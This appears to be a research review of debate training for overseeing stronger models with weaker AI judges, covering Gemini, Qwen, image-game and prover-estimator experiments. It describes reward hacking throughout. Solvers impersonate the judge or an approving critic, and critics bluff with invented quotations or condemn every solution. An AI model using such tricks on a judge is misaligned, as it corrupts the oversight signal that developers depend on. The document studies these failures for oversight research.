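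These players chose their pixels by a search that could query the judge freely, not through training. Irving and colleagues deliberately kept the judge fixed, because training it alongside the players would require knowing the truth, which debate is supposed to do without. Many of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9, probably because players could reveal only bright pixels. An honest player couldn't point to a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke, so the rules of a debate can deny the honest side its best evidence.

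Irving and colleagues stressed that their game forces neither model to lie, because both can defend the same answer. Many later experiments with language models assigned the two debaters opposite answers, so one had to defend a wrong answer. Two sets of training runs from 2026 use a simpler game, in which one model proposes its own solution and a critic earns reward only when the judge rejects it. If the solution is correct, the critic can win only by misleading the judge.

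### A Gemini solver and critic before a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this simpler game in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a language model's verdicts supply the reward. The solver writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the critic reads it and responds, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both solver and critic with the same weights, and it can reason privately before each turn. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen.

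The problems resemble those of the AIME competition. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems when attempting them itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the training.

The judge gives eight independent verdicts on each debate. With r for the share that favour the solver,

solver's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

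The two rewards always add up to 1, so no verdict can raise the total. This removes the incentive that led Soft-SVeRL's self-verifying model to answer "yes" to everything. For each problem, the trainer picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it after the same preceding text, and compares the resulting rewards. Kenton and colleagues used correct answers only to measure the results, not for training.

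For comparison, they trained solvers on the same judge's verdicts without a critic, and another on the correct answers. They measured how well the verdicts tracked the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. With TP and FP for the correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN for the wrong and correct solutions that it rejects,

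MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

In an invented example, a judge reviews 70 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones. If it accepts 63 of the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones, it is right 84% of the time and has an MCC of 0.61. If the solver's tricks lead the judge to accept 69 of the correct ones and 27 of the wrong ones, its accuracy only falls to 72%, but its MCC drops to 0.20.

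### Training with and without the critic

| Source of the solver's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6 |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 4 | 74.7 |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers, but the gain was only 2 points. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but note that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The four debate runs also differed in their word limits and prompts.

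After accuracy peaked, the solver trained without a critic kept gaining reward while its accuracy fell and the judge's MCC steadily declined. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. What happens after the peak matters more because developers who have no correct answers can't tell when accuracy is highest, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't drop if they train past that point.

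The solvers trained without a critic learned to add comments to their solutions in which they impersonated the judge or an approving critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Over the same training, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One problem concerned a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile, while the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day. The task was to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch, given that the secretary had already typed letter 8. The solver assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and go straight to the top, which gives 128 orders. The correct answer is 704, which includes cases where the boss delivers letter 9 before lunch or after the secretary has typed more of the pile. After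 its calculation, the solver described an imagined critic who could find no flaws and an imagined judge who found the logic clean, and it predicted an "easy win". The real judge repeated the solver's steps and accepted the answer.

The solvers trained with a critic still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but they didn't develop the impersonation. Some critiques were what debate is meant to produce. In one late example, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of a product and gave about 15.86. The critic pointed out that the solver's calculation required an equation to have three positive solutions when it had only one, so the product could never take that value. The judge rejected the answer.

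The critic also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem had to be real. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. Most runs had instructed it to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. A critic instructed to find the strongest evidence against each solution ended up behaving the same, so the reward had overridden the instruction. The reward also overrode an instruction to be dishonest. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, it did so at first, but training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. However, a prompt to deceive is a mild form of misalignment, and a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct.

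A steady win rate in self-play could mean that neither side is learning, or that both are improving equally fast. To distinguish these cases, Kenton and colleagues set solvers against critics saved slightly earlier or later in training. Later solvers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same solver only until about 25%. After that, the win rates were fairly stable and showed no clear cycling.

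### Why critiques needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favor longer critiques, whether or not they were right, so the critic earned more reward for writing them. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed in such runs. They point out that the critic also has the advantage of moving second, because it can design its attack for the solver's one solution, which must withstand every attack.

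A judge that rejects nearly everything gives the solver little incentive to produce correct solutions rather than wrong ones. The inspection game has a similar reject-everything outcome, but here the critic's training pushes the judge towards it. In their main runs, Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. They think critics will probably exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

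The 100-word limit may leave a critic unable to explain a subtle mistake, much as the honest player in the digit game couldn't reveal dark pixels. The limit also didn't make the critics honest. They still used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge recognise a catastrophic flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this behaviour because they would deploy only the solver's first response and discard the critic. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who has to argue the case regardless of guilt. But false attacks are tolerable only while the judge still rejects wrong solutions more often than correct ones.

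The judge may also limit how much a better critic can achieve. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so itself, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. It could evidently recognise many mistakes that it could not get the judge to accept. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too resistant to changing its verdict, or that its verdicts may be too noisy to learn from. One response is to train the judge too, but this removes the fixed reference point that a frozen judge provides.

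### Weakening the judge

If the judge can't solve the problems, it has to rely more on the debate. Kenton and colleagues tested this by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver exploited this weakened judge faster than the standard one. A critique slowed this exploitation, and letting the solver reply slowed it further. With the reply, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no reply. The reply made no difference with the standard judge, whose verdicts were already reliable without it.

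The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy results. The critic mostly bluffed the weakened judge by making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, it used bold type, capitals and accusations of its own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates. The exaggerated exchanges may have helped because each side gave the judge specific claims to check against the other's.

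### Qwen debaters and a Llama judge

Another research group also trained debaters in mid-2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. The solver and critic were the same Qwen3-30B-A3B model, the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from the harder levels of the MATH dataset. In the shorter version of the debate, the solver proposed a solution and the critic responded. The longer version added a reply from the solver and a final statement from the critic.

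The solver became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, its final accuracy under both forms of debate was between the results of training on the judge alone and training on correct answers, as the researchers had predicted. But in the longer debates, the judge's verdicts were correct much less often after the first 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

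The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emotional language, for example by calling it incomplete and insufficient as a proof, whether or not anything was missing. In the longer debates, it also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, which gave the solver nothing to rebut, and then declare it wrong in the final statement. When the researchers used the original Qwen model as a stronger judge, the same change happened more slowly and was less extreme.

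The solver improved while its reviewer got worse, which can happen if the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. In an invented example with 80 correct and 20 wrong solutions, the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so it is right 86% of the time. After the critic's training, it accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones, so it is right only 35% of the time. A correct solution still receives a higher average reward than a wrong one (0.2 compared with 0.05), so training still favours correct solutions. However, the signal is weaker, and it disappears if the two acceptance rates become equal.

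The researchers blame two features of the game. First, the critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution, but not for honest criticism. Second, it has the last word. They suggest penalising the critic when the solver can show that an attack was spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They had not yet tested either change, and they worry that each might only lead to a subtler trick.

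### Why the results differ

Both of these features were also present in the main Gemini runs, where the critic earned 1 − r and spoke last. They can explain why critics learn to mislead, but not why the judge held up in one case and failed in the other. The two projects differed in several other ways:

| | Gemini runs | Qwen runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the original Qwen model |
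| Problems | Left the solver and critic much to learn | Mostly within the Qwen model's ability before training |
| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Last word | Critic, or solver in the version with a reply | Critic |
| Evidence for debate | Four runs in the main comparison | One random seed |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed informative for much longer | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

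The word limit is the best-supported explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' critics took over when there was no limit. It also fits the Qwen critics' behaviour, although no one has rerun those debates with shorter critiques. The judge's ability matters too, since a stronger judge slowed the decline in the Qwen runs and a weakened one encouraged bluffing in the Gemini runs.

The choice of problems may have contributed. Kenton and colleagues believe that the other group limited the length of its model's reasoning because the model could already solve most of the MATH problems. Easier problems lead to more correct solutions, which have no real flaws for a critic to find. The critic is then rewarded mainly for learning to discredit good work. On harder problems, it is rewarded more often for looking for real mistakes.

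The evidence on who should have the last word is mixed. Giving it to the solver helped the weakened Gemini judge, but it also added a turn, so the extra argument may explain the benefit. The Qwen solver could also reply, but the critic waited until after the reply to attack, and a rebuttal offers little protection when the critic can save its main accusation for later.

The Qwen results are also preliminary. The researchers had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the solver-only comparison, and they had not compared the trained critic with a fixed one.

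### Does the critic have to learn?

Kenton and colleagues tried frozen critics and found that they worked no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. They concluded that training the critic along with the solver was essential. This claim is important for debate training, but it rests on preliminary experiments for which they give no figures.

Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different result in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). They imitated training, without training any weights, by generating many outputs and selecting the most successful ones. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read each critique and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

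To imitate a stronger critic, they drew ten of a solution's critiques and kept the one that lowered its score most. To imitate a stronger solver, they drew ten solutions and kept the one with the highest score after criticism. If the 50 solutions are ranked from lowest to highest, the chance of ending up with the one at rank k is

(k/50)¹⁰ − ((k − 1)/50)¹⁰

The best-scoring solution is chosen 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pick. The calculation can strengthen one side without the other, so it separates the effect of having a critic from the effect of improving the critic.

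On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, even when its critiques were not selected. Also selecting stronger critiques made no significant difference to accuracy on LiveCodeBench, formal proofs or the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Letting the solver reply helped with the programs and puzzles but hurt with the proofs.

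The results behind the average varied by problem. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, stronger critics helped because they more often found an input on which the program failed. In one case, the program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching path. The weaker critique tested a centre with two neighbours and accepted the program's answer of 6. The stronger critique gave the answer as 4 and completely persuaded the judge. The correct answer is 5, so the stronger critique was right that the program had failed but gave the wrong correction. On another problem, even the strongest critics couldn't find a failing input, and selecting them made the solver less accurate.

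These results don't refute the claim by Kenton and colleagues. The main experiment used only 28 problems, and its uncertainty was too large to rule out a small benefit from better critics. The selection also happens separately for each problem, so a solver can't carry a trick from one problem to the next, as it could if its weights were trained. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, mathematical skill carried over to new problems much less well than the ability to please the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary less between problems than the mathematics does. A solver could learn a frozen critic's weaknesses in the same way, so training the critic would matter more over a long training run than in a selection of ten.

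The starting critics may also have differed. In the Arcadia Alignment experiments, the critic was much more capable than the judge from the start, while the Gemini critic initially solved slightly fewer problems than its judge. Kenton and colleagues don't describe their frozen critics in enough detail to tell whether those critics had the same disadvantage.

### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this difference in ability directly, also without training the debaters. Weaker judges decided whether stronger models' programs and puzzle solutions were correct. In the comparison condition, a model wrote a solution and then argued for it. In debate, the judge also heard from a critic, which was free to agree or disagree with the solution.

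They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, to see how often it had worked through the evidence itself instead of summarising what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself, without critic (%) | Judge checked for itself, with critic (%) |
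|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when both conditions hold. The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because there were only five pairs and both conditions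 failed together.

Where debate helped, it lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed its rejection rate for correct ones. Elasky and colleagues argue that wrong acceptances do more harm in training because they reward the solver for flawed work, whereas wrong rejections only withhold reward for good work. This fits the Qwen and Llama runs, where the solver improved even though the judge rejected many correct solutions. Further replies between solver and critic changed almost none of the verdicts.

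Elasky and colleagues suggest checking both conditions before using debate to supply rewards. But their critics could agree with a correct solution and had never been trained to win. A critic that passes the check may behave differently after thousands of updates that reward it only for rejections. During such training, the Gemini critic made concessions early on but later stopped, and the Qwen critic learned to use agreement to set up its attack. Developers would therefore have to repeat the check during training, using some problems whose answers they know.

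## Debate training in which the judge learns too

If developers know the answers to some problems, they can use those answers to train the judge as well as to test it. The judge may then learn to discount the tricks that debaters pick up, but because it changes during training, the known answers have to serve as the fixed standard. Debate is meant for questions without known answers, so a trained judge is useful only if it judges those better too.

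### Two experiments with language models

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained a judge and debaters in parallel. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test on long passages, with each question cut down to two possible answers. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge saw only the question, the two answers and an argument for each, with marks showing which quotations a program had verified. All the models started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2.

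One debater model argued for both answers, without seeing the opposing argument. With s_A and s_B for the judge's raw scores for answers A and B, the main rewards were

reward for arguing A = s_A − s_B

reward for arguing B = s_B − s_A

In a random share of the debates, the judge also took a training step towards the correct answer after reading the arguments, so it kept learning from what the debaters were currently writing.

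On 500 questions left out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. Each version of the judge faced the same range of debaters, so the rise reflects better judging rather than better arguments. A "blind" judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%.

In earlier runs, where the judge was not trained, the debater learned to use phrases that swayed the judge. When arguing for the wrong answer, it would open by conceding that the right one might appear correct "at first glance", much as the Qwen critic later used agreement to set up an attack. Radhakrishnan reported that training the judge in parallel solved this problem, but warned that longer training might produce other tricks. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

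In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did find that effect, using harder questions from the same dataset. Before debate training began, they fine-tuned their judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from two earlier studies, partly because the original model agreed with a lone debater 72% of the time. They then kept the judge fixed while an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model learned to win debates. The unchanged judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the debater's starting version, so the gain came from the arguments.

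Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues without an opponent for an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time. Training made the consultant more persuasive, raising the share of cases in which the judge sided with it from 36% to about 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as its starting version, while the consultant quoted less.

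Much of debate's advantage came from letting the judge hear both sides. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant and 75% when it read consultants for both answers side by side. Debate raised this only to 77%, so any benefit from rebuttals was small. Arnesen and colleagues also found that verdicts were equally accurate when debates had a single turn and neither side could reply.

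### A judge that sees four cells of an image

An image experiment from August 2026 compared debate with consultancy under a judge that kept learning, which neither of the two experiments above did. It used an extended version of Irving and colleagues' digit game, which divides each image into 36 cells. The judge, a small neural network, sees only four cells and must choose among ten classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. The executor, here called the proposer, sees the whole image and names a class.

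In consultancy, the proposer also chooses all four cells. Unlike Arnesen and colleagues' consultant, it may pick whichever class it can make most convincing. In debate, the proposer and a critic choose two cells each. In the simplest version, the critic names no class and tries only to lower the judge's score for the proposer's class.

The agents search for the best play against the current judge and have no weights to train. The judge then takes one training step towards the true class, and the agents search again. The judge's loss is the average of −log p(true class), the same as the verifier's in prover-verifier games.

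The judge's weights affect this loss by determining both how the judge reads the cells and which cells the agents choose. Each training step accounts only for how the judge reads the cells. The researchers justify this by noting that the agents choose from a finite list, so a very small change in the judge usually leaves their choice the same. Training then amounts to gradient descent on a single function, with no second learner that the judge must adapt to.

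In the xy game used to explain GANs, the players circled the equilibrium because each lagged behind the other. Suppose instead that y must lie between −1 and 1 and always jumps to its best reply, which is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. The loss for x is then |x|, so each step of size η moves x closer to zero until x is within η of zero, where it hops back and forth.

In the image game, the agents try to change the judge's score for a class, which is not the same as raising its loss, so the loss can jump when they switch to other cells. In principle, the judge could keep moving back and forth across the point where the agents switch, though the researchers saw no instability in practice. Language-model debaters could bring the cycling back, because they have their own weights and would lag behind the judge.

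### The frozen judge

The researchers first froze a judge trained on randomly chosen cells, then varied how hard the agents searched. At the weakest setting, an agent reveals cells at random. At stronger settings, it picks at random from a shorter list of its best options, and at the strongest it always picks the best one. This method, called quantilisation, limits how far an agent can exploit errors in the score it is trying to raise.

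At the weakest setting, the proposer names the class with the highest average score over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. On handwritten digits, this class is correct 93.5% of the time, while the judge is right only 60.6% of the time when it sees one random set.

The table shows how often the proposer named the right class, which is the accuracy that matters most if developers plan to use the proposer's answers. The "whitened" images are altered so that every class has the same average image and the same correlations between pixels, leaving only subtler patterns to recognise. The debate column is for the version in which the proposer reveals both of its cells before the critic replies.

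| Images | Random cells (%) | Consultancy, full search (%) | Debate, full search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.0 |
| Clothing | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.5 |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.3 |
| Photographs | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| Photographs, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

As the consultant searched harder, its accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points, because it found unusual sets of cells that made the judge confident in a wrong class. Debate's accuracy stayed within about 4 points of its starting level on all six kinds of image. The critic chose two of the cells, which was enough to keep the proposer from assembling the most misleading sets, whether or not the critic found the truth.

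Debate added little beyond this protection. Even at its best setting with equally strong agents, it beat randomly chosen cells by at most 2.9 points. Larger gains were possible on the original photographs, where an agent that chose cells to support the class that a classifier recognised from the full image could raise the judge's accuracy to 70.2%. The researchers concluded that debate acted mainly as a regulariser, limiting over-optimisation, and that the judge gained little from the contest itself.

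### The judge that keeps learning

The researchers then trained a separate judge for each form of debate and for consultancy. In the main comparison, the judge also saw which class the proposer had named. They tested three kinds of critic: one that only attacks, one that names its own class before the cells appear, and one that names its own class afterwards. The table again gives the proposer's accuracy. In the debates it covers, the proposer reveals both of its cells first.

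| Protocol | Digits (%) | Clothing, whitened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4 | 75.5 |
| Debate, critic only attacks | 93.4 | 75.4 |
| Debate, critic names a class before the cells | 94.0 | 76.2 |
| Debate, critic names a class after the cells | 94.1 | 75.5 |

No version of debate was meaningfully better than consultancy. When the two sides alternated single cells, debate did 4 to 10 points worse than in the table, and the researchers could not explain why. In a separate run on photographs, debate led consultancy by 46.0% to 44.9%, a difference they estimated was not statistically significant.

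The consultant's recovery in accuracy on whitened clothing, from 50.6% to 75.5%, exaggerates the effect of training the judge, because the agents facing trained judges searched only about 1,300 sets of cells per image instead of all 58,905, and the judges had a different design. But other runs suggest that weaker search is not the main explanation. With a judge trained for each level of search, increasing the consultant's search from 324 sets to 1,296 raised its accuracy on whitened clothing from 73.6% to 76.6%, whereas searching more had made it less accurate against the frozen judge.

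The trained judge learned to usually adopt the class that the proposer named, so its accuracy matched the proposer's almost exactly in every version. This differs from collusion because the judge still learned from the true labels. When the cells showed that a claim was false, accepting it raised the judge's loss, so the judge learned to score such claims lower. If the judge had accepted every claim equally, the proposer would have had no incentive to name the right class.

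The judge can discipline the proposer only on the basis of what it sees. To a judge with four cells and a small network, some false claims look better than the truth, and the proposer will make them. Training can therefore settle at an accuracy well below the 97.0% that a classifier with the full image achieves on whitened clothing.

The researchers also tested whether the judge benefited from being shown that an opponent had chosen some of the cells. They trained other judges on debates that presented the cells in random order, without showing who had revealed them. These judges did about as well, so when the judge had the proposer's class, it made little use of that information.

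Debate has a handicap in this game because the critic chooses half of the evidence to hurt the proposer's case. With only four cells in total, the judge gets less useful information than it does from a consultant. The researchers gave debate and consultancy the same number of cells because they think a good protocol should do better with the same amount of evidence, but they suggest trying three cells for the proposer and one for the critic.

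### When both agents name the same class

In another set of runs, the judge saw the cells but not the classes that the agents had named. One form of debate then made the judge's verdicts almost useless. Its critic named a class after hearing the proposer's but before either had revealed a cell, and the proposer tried to raise

judge's score for the proposer's class − judge's score for the critic's class

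while the critic tried to lower it. Suppose the proposer names 3, and the best the critic can do with any other digit is to hold the scores to 0.6 for the 3 and 0.3 for its own digit. The difference is 0.3 in the proposer's favour. If the critic also names 3, the difference is always zero, so that is its better choice. But neither agent then has any reason to care which cells the judge sees.

This resembles the uninformative equilibria of prover-verifier games, except that here the proposer's answer is usually right. The table gives results for digits, where the proposer again reveals both of its cells first.

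| Protocol | Judge right (%) | Proposer right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8 | – |
| Critic only attacks | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Critic names a class before the cells | 58.4 | 93.8 |
| Critic names a class after the cells | 87.8 | 88.1 |

The judge was right 58.4% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that saw random cells. Measuring only the proposer's answers would have hidden this. Letting the judge see the named classes would have hidden it too, because the judge could then copy the proposer. Under the same rule, a judge that could see the named classes was right 94.0% of the time.

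The remedy is to have the critic name its class only after all the cells are visible. The critic can then pick the strongest rival class, so the proposer avoids a loss only if the cells make its own class the judge's top choice. This again rewards the proposer for showing useful evidence. But once its class is ahead, stronger evidence doesn't increase its reward, which may be why the judge did worse than with a critic that only attacked.

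The researchers still prefer the late-naming rule because a critic that never has to offer an alternative can attack without risk, which might make the judge doubt good answers. The Qwen critics that condemned every solution did not have to offer an alternative, and no one has tested whether making such a critic commit to its own answer would restrain it. Requiring the two agents to give different answers would also prevent the tie, but the researchers think this is impractical for open-ended questions, where it is hard to tell whether two differently worded answers really differ.

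### A falling loss and a failing judge

In another design, the researchers trained the judge to estimate only the probability that the proposer's class was right. The proposer was trained to raise this estimate and the critic to lower it. In 10 of the 13 runs, the proposer's accuracy ended between 9.8% and 10.3%, which is about chance with ten classes. The best of the other three reached 20.4%. The judge's loss still fell steadily throughout training, so anyone watching only the loss would have thought the judge was improving.

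A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the proposer picks classes at random, so a tenth of its claims are right. A judge that gives every claim a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.693. If it gives every claim 10% instead, its loss is

−0.1 × log 0.1 − 0.9 × log 0.9 = 0.325

The loss has more than halved, although the judge has learned nothing about images. The proposer now gets the same score whichever of the ten classes it names, so training doesn't push it toward the right one, and a tenth of its claims are still right. The researchers abandoned this design without establishing that this was the cause, but the verifier in *RL Tango* began to reject everything for a similar reason.

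Their remedy is to train the judge to produce what the debate is supposed to produce, here a probability for each of the ten classes. Each label then identifies the right class, whereas a "no" only rules out one of the ten. The loss is also harder to misread. If the classes are equally common, a judge that knows nothing about an image can do no better than a loss of log 10, or 2.30, however bad the proposer's claims are. To go lower, it must get information about the true class from the cells or the claims.

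Most questions put to language models don't have ten fixed answers. For these, the researchers suggest asking the judge how likely each debater's answer is to be right and rewarding it for accurate estimates. This design is close to the one that failed, so it would need safeguards like those in *RL Tango*, such as extra weight for the rarer label and a separate reward for correct answers.

The judge in the failed runs had true labels throughout, yet its loss was still not a reliable sign of progress. Scores can also mislead when a judge and a policy (the executor) evolve together. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) models this process at a scale small enough to calculate every possible outcome. In the basic version, real quality stopped improving after one iteration, while the system's own score kept rising and the judge drifted away from true quality. Slowing the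 judge's changes or correcting it from outside helped most. Developers therefore need to measure the executor's accuracy separately, on questions that neither side trains on.

### From images to language models

The image results are a warning about how to interpret debate experiments, but they are weak evidence that debate has no advantage over consultancy for language models. Images suit consultancy unusually well because even random cells usually point to the right class, whereas four random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it. The agents also can't explain anything. In theory, debate helps a judge with limited computing power by letting it use work the debaters have already done, and a few image cells convey very little of that work.

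In one experiment, the agents could attach a symbol, 0 or 1, to each cell as a minimal form of argument. The judge took the symbols into account, but the proposer mostly used them to repeat the class it had already named, and accuracy hardly changed. Such symbols get their meaning only through training, so this result is weak evidence about debates in ordinary language.

The researchers recommend training the judge in future debate experiments because a frozen judge makes it hard to tell whether debate gives the judge better reasons or only makes the judge harder to exploit. This question also applies to the debate runs of Kenton and colleagues, where the critic helped mainly by reducing how much the solver exploited the frozen judge. Protection from exploitation would still be valuable wherever developers can't train the judge well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker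 AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes preventing such exploitation as an open challenge and tests panels of judges.

Radhakrishnan proposed a test of whether a judge's training carries over to new questions. Developers would train debaters and a judge together on many tasks with known answers, then freeze the judge and continue training the debaters on a task the judge had never seen. They would use the known answers to that task only to check the judge's verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues' judge passed an easier version of this test. It had not seen the debaters' arguments before, but it had been trained on debates about the same kind of reading questions.

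## Prover-estimator debate: a theoretical guarantee and a failed training run

Even a well-trained judge may accept a false argument if neither debater can show where the flaw is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. In tests with human debaters and judges on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but whose mistake neither could locate.

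### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose two models debate whether 91 is prime. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, although this test doesn't reveal what divides it. A dishonest debater can still argue that 91 is prime because no number from 2 to 5 divides it and no number from 6 to 9 does. One of these subclaims must be false, and the opponent soon finds that 7 divides 91.

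If 91 is replaced with the product of two random primes that each have hundreds of digits, a similar test still shows quickly that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The opponent knows that one of the ranges contains a factor, but not which one. If the debater splits the disputed range into ten in each round, an opponent who must guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of still following the flaw after five rounds. In the earlier debate about the number of primes below a million, the opponent could count the primes in each half, so it always knew which half to attack.

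The judge can't reject every long argument of this kind, because a dishonest critic can also claim that a valid proof contains a mistake it can't locate. Inspecting a step is unlikely to show the judge whether the proof is valid, since the step will almost always be correct even if the proof isn't.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to distrust the factoring argument. Their physics debates worried them more, because for every question they studied they could build false arguments that were hard to distinguish from true ones. In such an argument, the debater picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim supports its answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, it is either defending something true or has collected enough false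 premises to support almost anything.

### Probabilities instead of accusations

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. The executor is a prover, and the critic is an estimator that says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Their corrected version of July 2026, which replaces a main theorem that contained an error, works as follows:

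1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, about right or too high. It also splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the original claim would then hold.
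5. The prover picks one subclaim to dispute. The estimator's probability for it replaces the earlier one, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. After the last split, the prover again says whether the estimator's probability is too low or too high, and a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

In each round, with p for the probability in dispute,

prover's reward = weight × s × (outcome − p)

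Here s is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The outcome is 1 if the claim is judged to hold and 0 otherwise. The judge decides this in the last round, and the draw decides it in earlier rounds. The prover also gets a small opening reward if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability. The estimator's reward is always the negative of the prover's. The weights grow from round to round, so the judge's verdict counts most.

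In the factoring example, the estimator runs the quick test and gives "prime" a probability of 0. The prover says this is too low, splits the search into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Suppose exactly one range does contain a factor. The estimator answers that one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, but every draw includes a false one. The outcome is 0, as the estimator predicted, and the prover earns nothing.

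The prover then picks a range and says that 90% is too low. To keep the example short, suppose the judge can check this range directly. Leaving the weight aside, the prover gains 0.1 if the range has no factor and loses 0.9 if it has one:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

It can do better only by knowing where the factor is. The estimator has neutralised the argument without finding the flaw.

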